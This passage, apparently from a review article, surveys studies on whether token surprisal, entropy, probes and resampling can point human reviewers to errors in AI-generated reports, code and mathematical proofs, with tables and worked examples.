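The new score leads in every row, but on the longer texts it is not much better than guessing. Its lead on FELM depends on weighting the five domains equally. When all 847 answers are pooled, mean surprisal does slightly better, at 0.58 against 0.56. Two scores that use the probabilities of all the candidate tokens do better than both on FELM, at 0.63 and 0.65. On RAGTruth, averaging over each sentence and taking the least confident sentence reaches 0.67.

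The RAGTruth figure of 0.59 also mixes different kinds of text. When Qiao and colleagues compared answers of similar length from the same task and the same scoring model, the answer with an error had the higher risk in only 52% of pairs. Much of the 0.59 may therefore come from differences in length, task or model. Length matters because a longer answer has more pairs of words, and so more chances of an unlikely one. On the short-answer benchmarks, a threshold that caught 80% of the wrong answers also flagged 30% of the correct answers in the shortest quarter and 71% of those in the longest.

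The most relevant test for directing a reviewer used the 411 RAGTruth answers that contain an error, in which people had marked the wrong words. The pair that the score ranked first overlapped a marked error in 14% of the answers, and at least one of the top three pairs did in 36%. Ranking tokens by lowest probability instead gave 1% and 25%. A reviewer who read only the top pair would miss the error in about six out of seven of these answers.

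Two cases from RAGTruth show when the score works and when it fails. One answer stated that "France opposed Indian involvement in the Vietnam War", although the source said that India had opposed American involvement. The score flagged "opposed Indian" and ranked the answer in the top 0.1% for risk, while mean surprisal ranked it below the middle. Another answer gave oven instructions for baking hard-boiled eggs that were not in its source. The model assigned a high probability to every word of the instructions, and the score flagged the harmless phrase "Based on" instead.

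Appendix E of the paper counts high-confidence errors, meaning wrong answers whose mean surprisal is no higher than that of the median correct answer. With a threshold that flags 10% of correct answers, Lowest Span Confidence caught 9.4% of these errors, no better than flagging answers at random. It caught only 14.7% of the other errors.

### Surprisal and contradiction

A report can also contradict its source or an earlier page. Shi, Hauer and colleagues (2026), in *Word Surprisal Correlates with Sentential Contradiction in LLMs*, tested whether surprisal rises when a sentence contradicts the one before it. They put pairs of sentences into the frame "Since …, therefore …", measured surprisal with four small open-weight models, and averaged it over the content words in the second sentence.

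On simple facts from Wikidata, such as the capital of Malta, the average separated contradictions from consistent statements almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 1.00. These cases are easy because the first sentence gives the right answer and the second has one wrong word in a fixed template. On ordinary sentences that people wrote and labelled, the AUROC was 0.67 to 0.70. On short stories about who is in which room, it ranged from 0.56 to 0.87.

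Nearly all of these results were statistically significant, which means only that chance alone would rarely produce them. With 1,000 pairs, half of them contradictions, an accuracy of about 53% is enough for significance. Shi and colleagues also tried a more natural mix in which 31% of the pairs were contradictions. Someone who never predicted a contradiction would be right 69% of the time, and the surprisal threshold was right about 71% of the time. The AUROC was 0.72, so the ranking contains some information, but the significance test doesn't measure how many errors the ranking would help a reviewer find in an afternoon.

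Surprisal can miss contradictions, which matters for checking real reports. After "John is not in the kitchen", Llama gave "kitchen" one of the lowest surprisal scores among possible endings for "John is in the". The earlier mention had made the word more likely, and the "not" had too little effect. In a similar case without a negation, the same model identified the contradiction when the researchers asked about it directly. Asking a model whether two passages conflict may therefore reveal errors that its token probabilities don't.

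An early error can also raise the surprisal of later correct statements. With no preceding sentence, "Valletta" had a surprisal of 0.16 as the capital of Malta. After a false statement that the capital was Brasília, in the "Since …, therefore …" frame, its surprisal rose to 12.8. A high score late in a long report may therefore be a reason to recheck earlier pages.

The study gives each sentence one score and doesn't test whether the most surprising word is the one that causes the contradiction. Its results, like most of those for Lowest Span Confidence, are better evidence about which passages to suspect than about which words to check.

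### Invented names, dates and citations

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful evidence on long answers, in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They asked models for detailed answers on subjects such as law, medicine and history. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web and labelled each entity in the answers (such as a name, date, quantity or citation) as supported or not. Each entity's score was the highest score of any token in it, so the test measures how well a method picks out the wrong details within a text.

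The researchers compared simple scores with two kinds of probe. The linear probe reads the model's hidden states and leaves the model unchanged. The LoRA probe also adds a small set of trainable weights to the model, which can slightly alter what the model writes. Both produce scores while the model is writing, so a tool could highlight a doubtful citation as soon as it appears.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B. The first figure in each cell is the AUROC, and the second is the share of wrong entities found when the threshold flags 10% of the correct ones.

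| Method | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Short trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.71, 30% | 0.64, 24% | 0.81, 50% |
| Entropy | 0.71, 30% | 0.65, 24% | 0.84, 55% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71, 39% | 0.60, 26% | 0.81, 55% |
| Linear probe | 0.87, 65% | 0.87, 65% | 0.95, 86% |
| LoRA probe | 0.90, 72% | 0.91, 71% | 0.98, 95% |

Suppose a report contains 200 names, dates and figures, 10 of them wrong. At the rates for long factual answers, surprisal would flag 3 wrong entities and 19 correct ones. A reviewer who checked those 22 would find 3 errors, compared with about 1 if they checked 22 at random. The LoRA probe would flag 7 wrong entities and also 19 correct ones. Surprisal is useful if nothing better is available, but it would miss most of the errors.

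All five methods did better on short trivia answers, which is a reason to distrust results from short questions when planning the review of a report. The trivia test was also easier because it kept only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. Similarly, probes that Obeso and colleagues trained only on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long text than probes trained on long text.

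To compute semantic entropy, the team cut the text just before each entity, sampled ten continuations and grouped them by meaning. This avoids generating ten whole reports but still takes ten samples per entity, and the results in the table are little better than those for surprisal.

Errors in the labels make the comparison less certain. In a test with planted errors, the labelling system caught 81% of them but also marked 16% of the unchanged entities as wrong. If 20% of entities were actually wrong, more than 40% of those the system marked as wrong would be correct. The system also counted an entity as wrong when the search found too little information about it. Models are often uncertain about obscure facts too, so this may make every score look better at finding errors than it is. The probes have a further advantage because they were trained on labels from the same system that labelled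 the test data.

Probes could still be useful for text from commercial models whose hidden states aren't available. When a probe on one model scored another model's answers, the AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on answers from the probe's own model. However, all five models were open-weight, and the probes did worse on text from larger ones. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a larger model's text may include correct facts that the smaller scoring model hasn't learned. This could cause many false alarms if a small open-weight model were used to check a report from one of the leading models of late 2026.

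*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) builds on this approach by replacing the linear probe with a small nonlinear network, and reports better detection. It also explains that this research concentrates on entities because a name or date has clear boundaries, whereas software often can't extract a claim until the sentence is complete.

*Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) reports even worse results for simple scores. The researchers divided 157 ChatGPT biographies into 18,785 short units, 15% of which were wrong, and had other models score them. With Llama 3 8B as the scoring model, surprisal, entropy and claim-conditioned probability each had an AUROC of 0.57. At its best threshold, surprisal found 74% of the wrong units, but only 18% of the units it flagged were wrong, barely more than the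 15% overall. ChatGPT's own probabilities might have done better than a second model's.

A method called Focus reached 0.78. It scores only keywords, adjusts for how common each word is, and adds part of earlier words' scores to later ones. At its best threshold, it found 66% of the wrong units, and 38% of the units it flagged were wrong.

Some of that improvement may come simply from checking the kinds of words and parts of sentences where errors are more common. In these biographies, 36% of numbers and 31% of proper nouns belonged to wrong units, compared with 12% of prepositions and similar words. The rate was 9% for the first six words of a sentence and 36% for the last six. A reviewer could use that pattern without token probabilities by first checking the numbers and names near the ends of sentences. A fair test of a score would compare it with this rule as well as with random choice.

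### Comparing predictions with and without the source

Many reports summarise documents that the reviewer also has. *Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) uses such documents to look for unsupported words in hospital discharge summaries. A language model is run on the finished summary twice, once with the patient's hospital record placed before it and once without, and the two sets of predictions are compared. If the record supports a word, the model should usually give that word a higher probability when the record is included.

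In one of their examples, the record and the summary both mention artificial tears. The summary also tells the patient to continue taking metoprolol, a heart drug, and the experts marked this instruction as unsupported. The probabilities below are invented.

| Word in the summary | Probability without the record | Probability with the record | Gain, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| artificial | 0.01 | 0.40 | 5.3 |
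| metoprolol | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| the | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The gain is log₂(probability with the record / probability without it). It separates "artificial" from "metoprolol", but the gain is also zero for "the", because grammar alone makes it likely. Xiao and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on up to 454 measurements per token for the smaller models and 886 for the larger ones. The most useful measurement was how much the record changed the model's raw scores across the whole vocabulary. The next most useful was the average probability of the ten surrounding tokens, probably because unsupported words tend to appear near each other.

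Medical experts had marked the unsupported words in 100 summaries by doctors and 100 by language models. Such words are rare, so the researchers relied mainly on AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. AUPRC is roughly the average precision as a reader works down the ranked list. A random ranking scores about the share of unsupported tokens. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) also recommends AUPRC when wrong tokens are sparse, because AUROC is less sensitive to how well a method finds them.

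| | Doctors' summaries | Models' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported tokens | 7.3% | 2.05% |
| AUPRC of Reverse Probing, across six models | 0.36–0.60 | 0.19–0.31 |
| AUPRC of the best rival method for each model | 0.09–0.13 | 0.13–0.21 |

In the two models for which the paper gives full results, plain token entropy was about as good as guessing at identifying text the hospital record didn't support, with an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.54.

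The results for model-written summaries matter more for checking AI output, and they are weaker. An AUPRC of 0.31 is about 15 times the random level, but most of the words a reviewer checked could still be sound. The sample is also small, because Xiao and colleagues held back a fifth of the summaries for testing, and 20 model-written summaries would contain only about 23 unsupported passages. With the two largest scoring models, at 70 billion parameters each, the method was only slightly better than the best competing method. The researchers suspect that larger models are more confident everywhere, but they also sampled the larger models' layers more sparsely in some tests.

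An unsupported statement may still be true, for example when a doctor knows about a prescription that the record omits. But if a report is supposed to rely only on the supplied documents, any unsupported statement is worth checking. The method needs only two passes over each summary, and processing 100 summaries took under 20 minutes, compared with seven to eight hours for methods that resample. However, it needs expert labels for training, and Xiao and colleagues tested it only on discharge summaries from one hospital.

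### Errors that no single word reveals

The evidence that surprisal finds errors is strongest for invented names, dates, numbers and citations, where the whole error is often in one or two tokens. Even so, surprisal found only about a quarter to a third of these errors in the larger Llama model's long answers at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

A false connection between real things is harder to locate. Obeso and colleagues give the example "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". The academy and the year are real, but the person may never have been elected. Their labelling system sometimes marked the whole phrase in such cases, but they list these errors as a main limitation of their method.

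Wrong inferences from correct facts are even harder to find. Suppose a report correctly states that accidents fell after a town installed speed cameras, then concludes that the cameras caused the fall. The conclusion may be wrong if accidents also fell in towns without cameras, but sentences like it are common, so every word could have low surprisal. The kitchen example suggests that even a direct contradiction can have low surprisal when its words fit the context.

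A report can mislead through emphasis without containing a false sentence. A report on a drug might spend three pages on a small benefit and half a sentence on a serious side effect. Every claim could pass a fact-check, and a benchmark that labels claims one at a time would count the report as correct.

Surprisal scores fail most clearly on omissions, because a side effect that the report never mentions has no token to score. The tests of long answers described here count only errors in the text, so a method that finds 70% of those errors may find none of the omissions.

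Resampling might help with omissions. If nine out of ten other versions of a report mention a side effect and the chosen version doesn't, software could show the reviewer the missing claim. None of these studies tried this, and it would miss anything that every version left out. A reviewer can also look for omissions by checking whether the main points of the source documents appear in the report.

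## Do the scores find faults in generated code?

Code is easier to check than a report in that a computer can run it. A test suite can show within seconds that a function returns wrong results. But a failed test doesn't identify the faulty line, and many programs have no tests when a reviewer first sees them.

Researchers linked faults to improbable code before language models wrote much code. According to *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026), Ray and colleagues found that in code written by people, defective code had higher entropy than correct code. Faults in a model's own code may be harder to find this way, because a model mostly writes tokens that it gives high probability.

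### Labelling the faulty lines

Gros and Devanbu had GPT-4o and the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder 7B write a program for each of 1,775 problems. The problems came from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short exercises, from LiveCodeBench, a set of harder programming puzzles, and from RepoCod, which uses functions from popular GitHub projects. They labelled the faults in four steps:

1. Run hidden tests on each program. GPT-4o passed 46% of the problems and Qwen passed 34%.
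2. Give each failed program to two stronger models, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, along with the failing tests and any reference solution, and ask for a minimal repair.
3. Keep the repair that passes every test and changes the fewest lines. If no repair passes, compare the program with the reference solution, or discard it if there is none.
4. Mark each token that the repair changes as wrong, along with any token that comes right after inserted code. A line is wrong if it contains a wrong token.

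Because of the rule about inserted code, these labels can mark an omission. For example, if a program lacks a check for empty input, the label falls on the token where the check should have been.

Some of the repairs were far from minimal. The stronger models' repairs to GPT-4o's programs changed an average of 16% of a program's tokens on HumanEval+, but 46% on LiveCodeBench. On the GitHub functions, more than half of the labels came from reference solutions, which differed from GPT-4o's programs in 64% of their tokens. Going by the paper's averages, about 2% of GPT-4o's tokens on HumanEval+ count as wrong, compared with about half on the GitHub functions. Many of the tokens counted as wrong in the GitHub functions may be harmless, because a reference solution can take a different approach from a program that needed only a small fix.

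### Comparing the scores line by line

Gros and Devanbu compared four kinds of score. The token-probability score for a line was the probability of its least likely token. For resampling, the model wrote five more versions of the program. A token's confidence was the share of those versions that kept it, and a line's confidence was the average over its tokens. For line ratings, the model reread its program, reasoned about it and gave each line a number from 0 to 1. The fourth kind used probes on the hidden states of a Qwen model, with either 0.5 billion or 7 billion parameters, as it processed the finished code.

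The table shows the results for lines. Each skill cell gives the Brier skill score before and after rescaling.

| Method | GPT-4o: AUROC | GPT-4o: skill | Qwen: AUROC | Qwen: skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.61 | −0.34, 0.03 | 0.55 | −1.18, 0.01 |
| Resampling | 0.72 | −0.13, 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.01, 0.13 |
| Model's line ratings | 0.75 | −0.18, 0.17 | 0.71 | −0.72, 0.10 |
| Probe, 0.5B model | 0.76 | 0.17, 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.30, 0.31 |
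| Probe, 7B model | 0.78 | 0.16, 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.29, 0.33 |

Token probability performs worst for both models, and for Qwen it is close to guessing. The small probe does almost as well as the large one, even on code from GPT-4o, whose hidden states are not public. Line ratings do much better here than claim ratings did in the SpanUQ study. Being able to reason about the code before rating it may have helped.

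These figures overstate how well the methods find the faulty line within a program. They pool lines from right and wrong programs and from all four sources, so a method can score well just by identifying programs that are likely to fail. For example, a probe that only distinguished GitHub functions from HumanEval+ exercises would rank many lines correctly, because a much larger share of GitHub lines count as wrong.

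### Why rescaling doesn't make token probability useful

Gros and Devanbu rescaled each score s with Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and b, to some labelled examples:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

If s contains little information about errors, the best fit sets a close to 0 and gives every line nearly the same probability, close to the overall share of lines that are correct. Rescaling GPT-4o's token probabilities cut the expected calibration error from 0.29 to 0.01, but the skill score was only 0.03, so the rescaled numbers were barely better than giving every line the same probability.

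*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) found the same thing for whole programs. CodeLlama, one of the four open models tested, solved 46% of the MBPP+ problems. Rescaling its average token probability cut the Brier score from 0.459 to 0.248. Forecasting 46% for every program would also give 0.46 × 0.54 = 0.248, so the improvement came entirely from learning the pass rate.

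None of the 17 uncertainty scores tested on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, including several based on resampling, had an AUROC above 0.70 for any model. Looking only at the least likely tokens didn't solve the problem. On BigCodeBench, a set of tasks that rely on software libraries, the least likely tenth of tokens had an average probability of 0.73 in CodeLlama's failing programs and 0.60 in its passing ones, so a reviewer who started with the programs containing the least likely tokens would have tended to read the correct ones first.

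### A wrong operator that looks safe

The function below should rotate the digits of a number to the right, or reverse them if the shift is greater than the number of digits. Its task is a simplified version of the one in Gros and Devanbu's example.

```python
def circular_shift(x, shift):
    digits = str(x)
    if shift >= len(digits):
        return digits[::-1]
    return digits[-shift:] + digits[:-shift]
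```

The operator should be ">". Rotating 12 by two places should give 12 again, but this function returns 21.

The numbers in the next table are invented. The last column shows the results of applying the resampling method to five more versions of the program. Four of these are identical except that the string has a name other than "digits". Each name, number, operator or punctuation mark counts as one token.

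| Line | Least likely token | Its probability | Surprisal (bits) | Average share of samples keeping each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `digits = str(x)` | `digits` | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.87 |
| `if shift >= len(digits):` (wrong) | `>=` | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| `return digits[::-1]` | `[` | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| `return digits[-shift:] + digits[:-shift]` | `-` | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The token with the highest surprisal is a variable name. The model could have called the string "s", "text" or "num_str", and the program would have worked the same way. The last line also has high surprisal because there are several correct ways to write the rotation. The faulty line has the lowest surprisal of the four because ">= len(" is common in code.

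Resampling does no better in this case, because all five new versions repeat the wrong operator and the changed name lowers the score of every line. If two of the versions had used ">", the faulty line's average would have fallen to 0.85, making it the first line to check. Renaming variables consistently before comparing the versions would remove the noise from the names, but the tool would still need to detect real faults where a program uses the wrong variable.

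*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) uses the term "token fragility" for the way one flipped operator or off-by-one index can break a program. It therefore averages only the highest token entropies in a program. That helps when the token that breaks the program has high entropy, but the ">=" in the example doesn't.

Klassert's master's thesis, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, also gives reason to doubt that uncertain tokens are the informative ones. Klassert trained probes to predict whether a whole program was correct. A probe using only low-entropy tokens had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.88 for one using only high-entropy tokens. Klassert suggests that high-entropy tokens may often be ambiguous but harmless choices.

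### Entropy where a program goes wrong

*AdaDec* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for entropy. The study compared failed programs by DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B with reference solutions to HumanEval problems. Software found differences in structure, and annotators marked the first token where the logic departed from the reference, such as a "return" where the program needed a loop. The median entropy was 1.26 at these 46 "drift points" and 0.03 at the other 2,889 tokens.

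That difference is large, but drift points make up only 1.6% of the tokens. About three-quarters of the drift points, or 35, had an entropy above 0.63. If one in ten of the other tokens also exceeded that level, a reviewer would have 324 tokens to check, 289 of them harmless. That is about seven tokens per program, which might be tolerable for short exercises but not for thousands of lines of code.

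Position may also explain part of the difference. Forty of the 46 drift points were at the start of a line, where a model chooses between words such as "if", "for" and "return". Earlier work that the paper cites found that tokens at the start of a line are harder to predict. Comparing drift points with correct line starts would have been a stricter test than comparing them with all other tokens. The annotators also ignored differences in variable names, so the result doesn't cover faults where a program uses the wrong variable.

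Still, some of the uncertain tokens do matter. *AdaDec* pauses when entropy is high, extends each of the three most likely candidates by a few tokens and keeps the one with the most probable continuation. It paused at about 7% of tokens and raised the share of problems solved on three benchmarks by an average of 3.6 to 7.6 percentage points. A computer can pause at many harmless tokens to improve a few important ones, but a reviewer has less time.

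In *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested models that can revise tokens in any order. These models can use the code on both sides of a token, whereas ordinary surprisal depends only on the text before it. The researchers took correct programs, replaced one operator, name or number in each with another of the same kind, and kept the programs that then failed their tests. In three existing models, the least likely token was the planted error in 9% to 18% of programs, and the five least likely tokens included it in 51% to 77%.

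Dream-7B gave correct tokens a probability 0.58 higher on average than wrong ones, by far the largest gap of the three models. Yet it ranked the error first less often than the other two did. A few harmless tokens with very low probabilities can push an error down the list, however large the average gap. For the same reason, the medians in AdaDec don't guarantee that errors would rank near the top.

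Standard training for these models covers only the tokens they fill in, so it doesn't teach them to give low probabilities to wrong tokens already in the program. The results that Zhang, Peng and colleagues report for the existing models are therefore weak evidence about ordinary language models. The team improved the ranking by also training on programs with visible errors.

### Code from real projects

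To see how well their probes worked on unfamiliar code, Gros and Devanbu trained them on three of the four sources and tested them on the fourth. The table shows the AUROC for lines in the GitHub functions. The first three methods needed no such training.

| Method | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Resampling | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Model's line ratings | 0.63 | 0.60 |
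| Probe, 0.5B model | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Probe, 7B model | 0.63 | 0.57 |

The probes lose most of their advantage over token probability. Some of that loss may come from testing on a single source, where a probe can't gain anything by telling sources apart, rather than from the code being unfamiliar. The AUROC of GPT-4o's line ratings also falls, from 0.94 on HumanEval+ to 0.63 here.

Resampling holds up best. Gros and Devanbu suggest that the models learned from a lot of GitHub code, so the variation between samples may reflect how well they learned it. The labels may also favour resampling, because its samples probably vary most on hard functions, where comparison with the reference marks most lines as wrong. A team without labelled examples from its own projects should probably still prefer resampling to a probe trained on exercises.

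Bugs in code written by people are also hard to locate. *Multi-task LLMs for Bug Classification* (Rozanov, 2026) trained a line-level classifier on Defects4J, a collection of bugs from Java projects, and gave it whole files. The classifier's top-ranked line was faulty in 16% of cases, and its top five included a faulty line in 40%. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) asked models to find the faulty lines in Defects4J. Without a bug report, the best model succeeded within ten attempts in only 5.83% of cases.

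### Screening programs before ranking lines

Klassert trained line-level probes on LiveCodeBench programs written by Qwen3-Coder and GPT-OSS-20B, with labels from repairs much like Gros and Devanbu's. On a mix of right and wrong programs, the AUROC for lines was between 0.72 and 0.76.

The scores don't separate faulty lines from correct ones well enough to be useful when faulty lines are rare. In one version of the data, 1.2% of Qwen3-Coder's lines were faulty, or 12 in every 1,000. A threshold that caught 8 of those 12 might also flag 30% of the 988 correct lines, producing 296 false alarms.

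Finding faulty lines is easier if the reviewer already knows that a program is wrong. The next table covers only such programs and shows how often the highest-ranked lines included at least one faulty line.

| | Qwen3-Coder | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Top line, probe | 62% | 49% |
| Top line, random order | 38% | 19% |
| Top three lines, probe | 81% | 71% |
| Top three lines, random order | 59% | 38% |
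| Share of all lines that are faulty | 42% | 17% |

For Qwen3-Coder, three lines chosen at random would include a faulty one 59% of the time, so the 81% is an improvement of only 22 percentage points. The improvement for GPT-OSS-20B is larger, from 38% to 71%.

These results suggest a two-stage workflow. Reviewers first use a whole-program score to select the programs that are probably wrong, then use a second score to rank the lines within them. Suppose 20 of 100 programs are wrong, and the first stage selects 16 of them along with 8 correct ones. A reviewer who reads the top three lines in each of these 24 programs reads 72 lines. At a hit rate of 81%, they would find a faulty line in about 13 of the 20 wrong programs.

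The first stage limits what the second can achieve. Klassert's best whole-program probes had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 on LiveCodeBench, but 0.64 to 0.73 on BigCodeBench. With weaker screening, a reviewer would miss more wrong programs and read more lines in correct ones. When a failing test is available, it is a much better first stage because it proves the program does something the test forbids.

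### Faults that tests and static analysis miss

Automatic checks should therefore come before any of these scores. A compiler or interpreter catches invalid syntax, and tests catch wrong results on the inputs they cover. Static analysers, which inspect code without running it, catch known dangerous patterns, such as a database query assembled from a user's input. In the digit example, one test with a shift equal to the number of digits would expose the fault.

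Most of the results above concern faults that tests exposed. These results are good evidence about code that has no tests yet, but weaker evidence about the faults left for people to find once the tests pass. Those faults include wrong results on untested inputs, missing safeguards and misunderstood requirements.

Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, studied the second kind of fault, programs that work but are insecure. For example, a function may pass its test but store passwords with a plain hash, which makes them easier to crack. Among programs that were written by 11 open models and passed their ordinary tests, 24% to 60% failed a security test. On a smaller set of tasks, the rates were 6% for Claude Opus 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

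Static analysers reported a relevant problem in 15% of the insecure programs and 12% of the secure ones. Ranking statements by the writing model's uncertainty was worse than a random order, putting the vulnerable statement first in 5% of programs rather than 9%. Resampling would also work poorly, because for 86% of the insecure programs, the model's other samples for the same task were all insecure too.

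Surprisal worked much better when Rahman and colleagues changed the instructions to the scoring model. They showed a model the finished program and asked it to copy the code, making changes only where needed. One prompt asked for a security review and the other for a style review. The score for each token, which they call audit pressure, is

audit pressure = surprisal under the security prompt − surprisal under the style prompt

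They set negative values to zero and added up the rest within each statement.

In one example, a calculator passes the user's text to "eval", a Python function that runs text as code. Under the style prompt, the model gave the token after "eval" a probability of 51%. Under the security prompt, the probability fell below 1%, which raised the token's surprisal by more than 5.6 bits. It fell because the model gave more probability to code that would parse the text safely. The writing model's uncertainty had been highest at a different line, a list of forbidden words.

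Audit pressure can also reveal some omissions. If the security reviewer would have inserted a check, the token after the gap becomes surprising, so the line after the missing check gets a high score.

The statement with the highest audit pressure was the vulnerable one in 58% of 4,091 insecure programs, and the top three included it in 85%. On a sample of 398 programs, asking GPT-5.6 Sol to name the vulnerable lines put the vulnerable statement first in 70%, compared with 54% for audit pressure.

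These programs may be easier than average, because Rahman and colleagues counted a statement as vulnerable only if a static analyser had also flagged it. The programs therefore underrepresent flaws that leave no visible pattern, including many missing checks. A separate test avoided this problem by using 808 pairs of insecure and secure reference programs and labelling the line that differed. Audit pressure ranked that line first in 77% of pairs, compared with 27% for a random order.

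All the methods that judged the code did poorly when the security tests checked for a requirement that the prompt never mentioned. For instance, a limit on the size of an uploaded file may be obvious to the people who run a website but appear nowhere in the instructions or the code. Finding that kind of fault requires a reviewer who knows what the program is for.

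## Do the scores find wrong steps in proofs?

A report with one wrong date may still be mostly usable, but one wrong step can void a whole proof. The step can also be hard to spot, because everything after it may follow correctly. Here is a short argument about a whole number n:

1. Suppose that 12 divides n².
2. Then 12 divides n.
3. So n = 12k for some whole number k.
4. Therefore n² = 144k², and 144 divides n².

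The conclusion is false, because 12 divides 6² = 36 but 144 doesn't. Step 2 is wrong because it applies a rule for prime numbers to 12, which isn't prime. Steps 3 and 4 follow correctly from step 2. A reviewer therefore needs to find the first wrong step, and would start in the wrong place if the score ranked step 4 highest.

Surprisal could easily miss this error. Textbooks often use the sentence "if p divides n², then p divides n" for a prime p, so a model might give every word of step 2 a high probability. Once step 2 is in the text, it makes steps 3 and 4 likely too.

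### Entropy over a whole solution

Entropy averaged over a whole solution helps predict whether the final answer is wrong. *REWIND* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having Qwen2.5-Math-7B solve each of the 500 competition problems in the MATH500 benchmark twenty times. Mean token entropy was 0.26 bits in solutions with right answers and 0.54 bits in those with wrong answers, and it separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.746. The highest entropy of any single token separated them less well, with an AUROC of 0.677.

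The model solved 463 of the problems on some attempts and failed on others. For 88% of these, the wrong solutions had higher mean entropy than the correct ones, so the difference isn't only because hard problems produce both more entropy and more errors.

But an average can't show where a solution went wrong. The extra entropy might come from the wrong step, or from a much later point where the error had led to an awkward fraction and the model had several ways to continue. The labels can't distinguish these cases because they record only whether the final answer was right.

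The signal was also weakest on problems that the model rarely solved, where a reviewer would need it most. The model's wrong solutions to these problems had lower entropy than its wrong solutions to problems it usually solved.

Ding and colleagues used entropy to choose where a model should rewrite its own solution. Their software finds the token with the highest entropy, moves back up to five tokens to the sharpest rise in entropy, and then to a natural break in the text if one is nearby. The model rewrites everything after that point, and the software uses the probabilities of the two versions to decide which to keep. Accuracy on MATH500 was 77.6% with this method and 72.6% with randomly chosen cuts.

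Some of that gain may come from the extra attempt, because the method adds one guided rewrite to every ten random ones. Even if all of it comes from better cuts, those cuts may be several steps before the error the reviewer has to find, because a rewrite can succeed from any point before the first wrong step.

### Entropy of single steps

*Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Meta-Cognition, but Need a Good Lens* (Ma, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested the scores on individual steps. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters attempted problems from three benchmarks, and the researchers scored each step using the model's probabilities or hidden states. The table shows the range of AUROC values across the three models.

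| Score for a step | GSM8K (school problems) | MATH500 (competition problems) | MinervaMATH (undergraduate or olympiad problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.61–0.72 | 0.55–0.64 | 0.53–0.57 |
| Perplexity (based on average surprisal) | 0.61–0.69 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.53–0.58 |
| Change in entropy | 0.50–0.64 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.48–0.50 |
| Change in hidden states between layers (better of two versions) | 0.52–0.72 | 0.59–0.60 | 0.55–0.60 |

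Entropy helps somewhat on school arithmetic, but no score exceeds 0.60 on the hardest problems. The results look even worse when few false alarms are allowed. With a threshold that flags 5% of the correct steps, entropy would catch 7% to 22% of the wrong steps on GSM8K and 1% to 9% on MinervaMATH. Flagging steps at random would catch 5%.

The study's labels are a weakness because they came from a process reward model, a model trained to grade the steps of a solution, and no person checked them. To test the labels, Ma and colleagues also measured how well each score picked the best of six solutions. The two evaluations agreed on the best score in only one of nine comparisons. Random mistakes in the labels would pull every AUROC towards 0.5, so the scores may be somewhat better than they appear in the table. Another weakness is that the models were small and none were trained for long reasoning.

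The researchers then adjusted each step's score by adding a discounted share of the scores of later steps. This raised the AUROC in about two-thirds of their tests. For Qwen on MinervaMATH, the AUROC for entropy rose from 0.53 to 0.65. But the adjusted score partly depends on how many steps remain, so some of the improvement may come from a step's position rather than its content.

### Confidence that models state while solving

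A step's position in a solution can account for a high AUROC. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, asked four open models to solve mathematics problems and to state after each step how confident they were that everything so far was correct. The study focused on problems that a model solved on only some attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first wrong step in 2,017 flawed solutions. In a test on 100 flawed solutions that people had already labelled, it picked the exact step in 85.

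| Model | Average confidence at the first wrong step | Errors where confidence fell by 10 points or more | AUROC of confidence, comparing steps at the same position | AUROC of step number alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1% | 1.6% | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2% | 8.7% | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Mistral-7B | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Phi-4 | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The stated confidence was almost useless. Step number did much better because the AUROC counted every step from the first error onwards as wrong, so late steps were labelled wrong more often than early ones. A score that only rose with each step would therefore do fairly well on this test, but a reviewer who followed it would start at the end, which is a poor way to find the first error.

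These results are about confidence that the models stated in words. Theron didn't measure token probabilities, so it doesn't show whether they would reveal errors that the stated percentages don't. The models also rated each step while still solving the problem. GPT-4o's ratings of lines of code, described earlier, were much more informative, perhaps because it gave them after rereading the finished program.

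In a second experiment, Theron replaced the model's rating at the first wrong step with either 95% or 10% and let the model continue. The low rating led to more correct answers in all four models. For Llama, the share rose from 10.6% to 20.8%. But a low rating after a correct step cut Llama's share of correct answers from 81.8% to 68.8%.

These figures give the precision that an error detector would need before its flags helped the model more than they hurt it:

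break-even precision = loss on correct steps / (gain on wrong steps + loss on correct steps)

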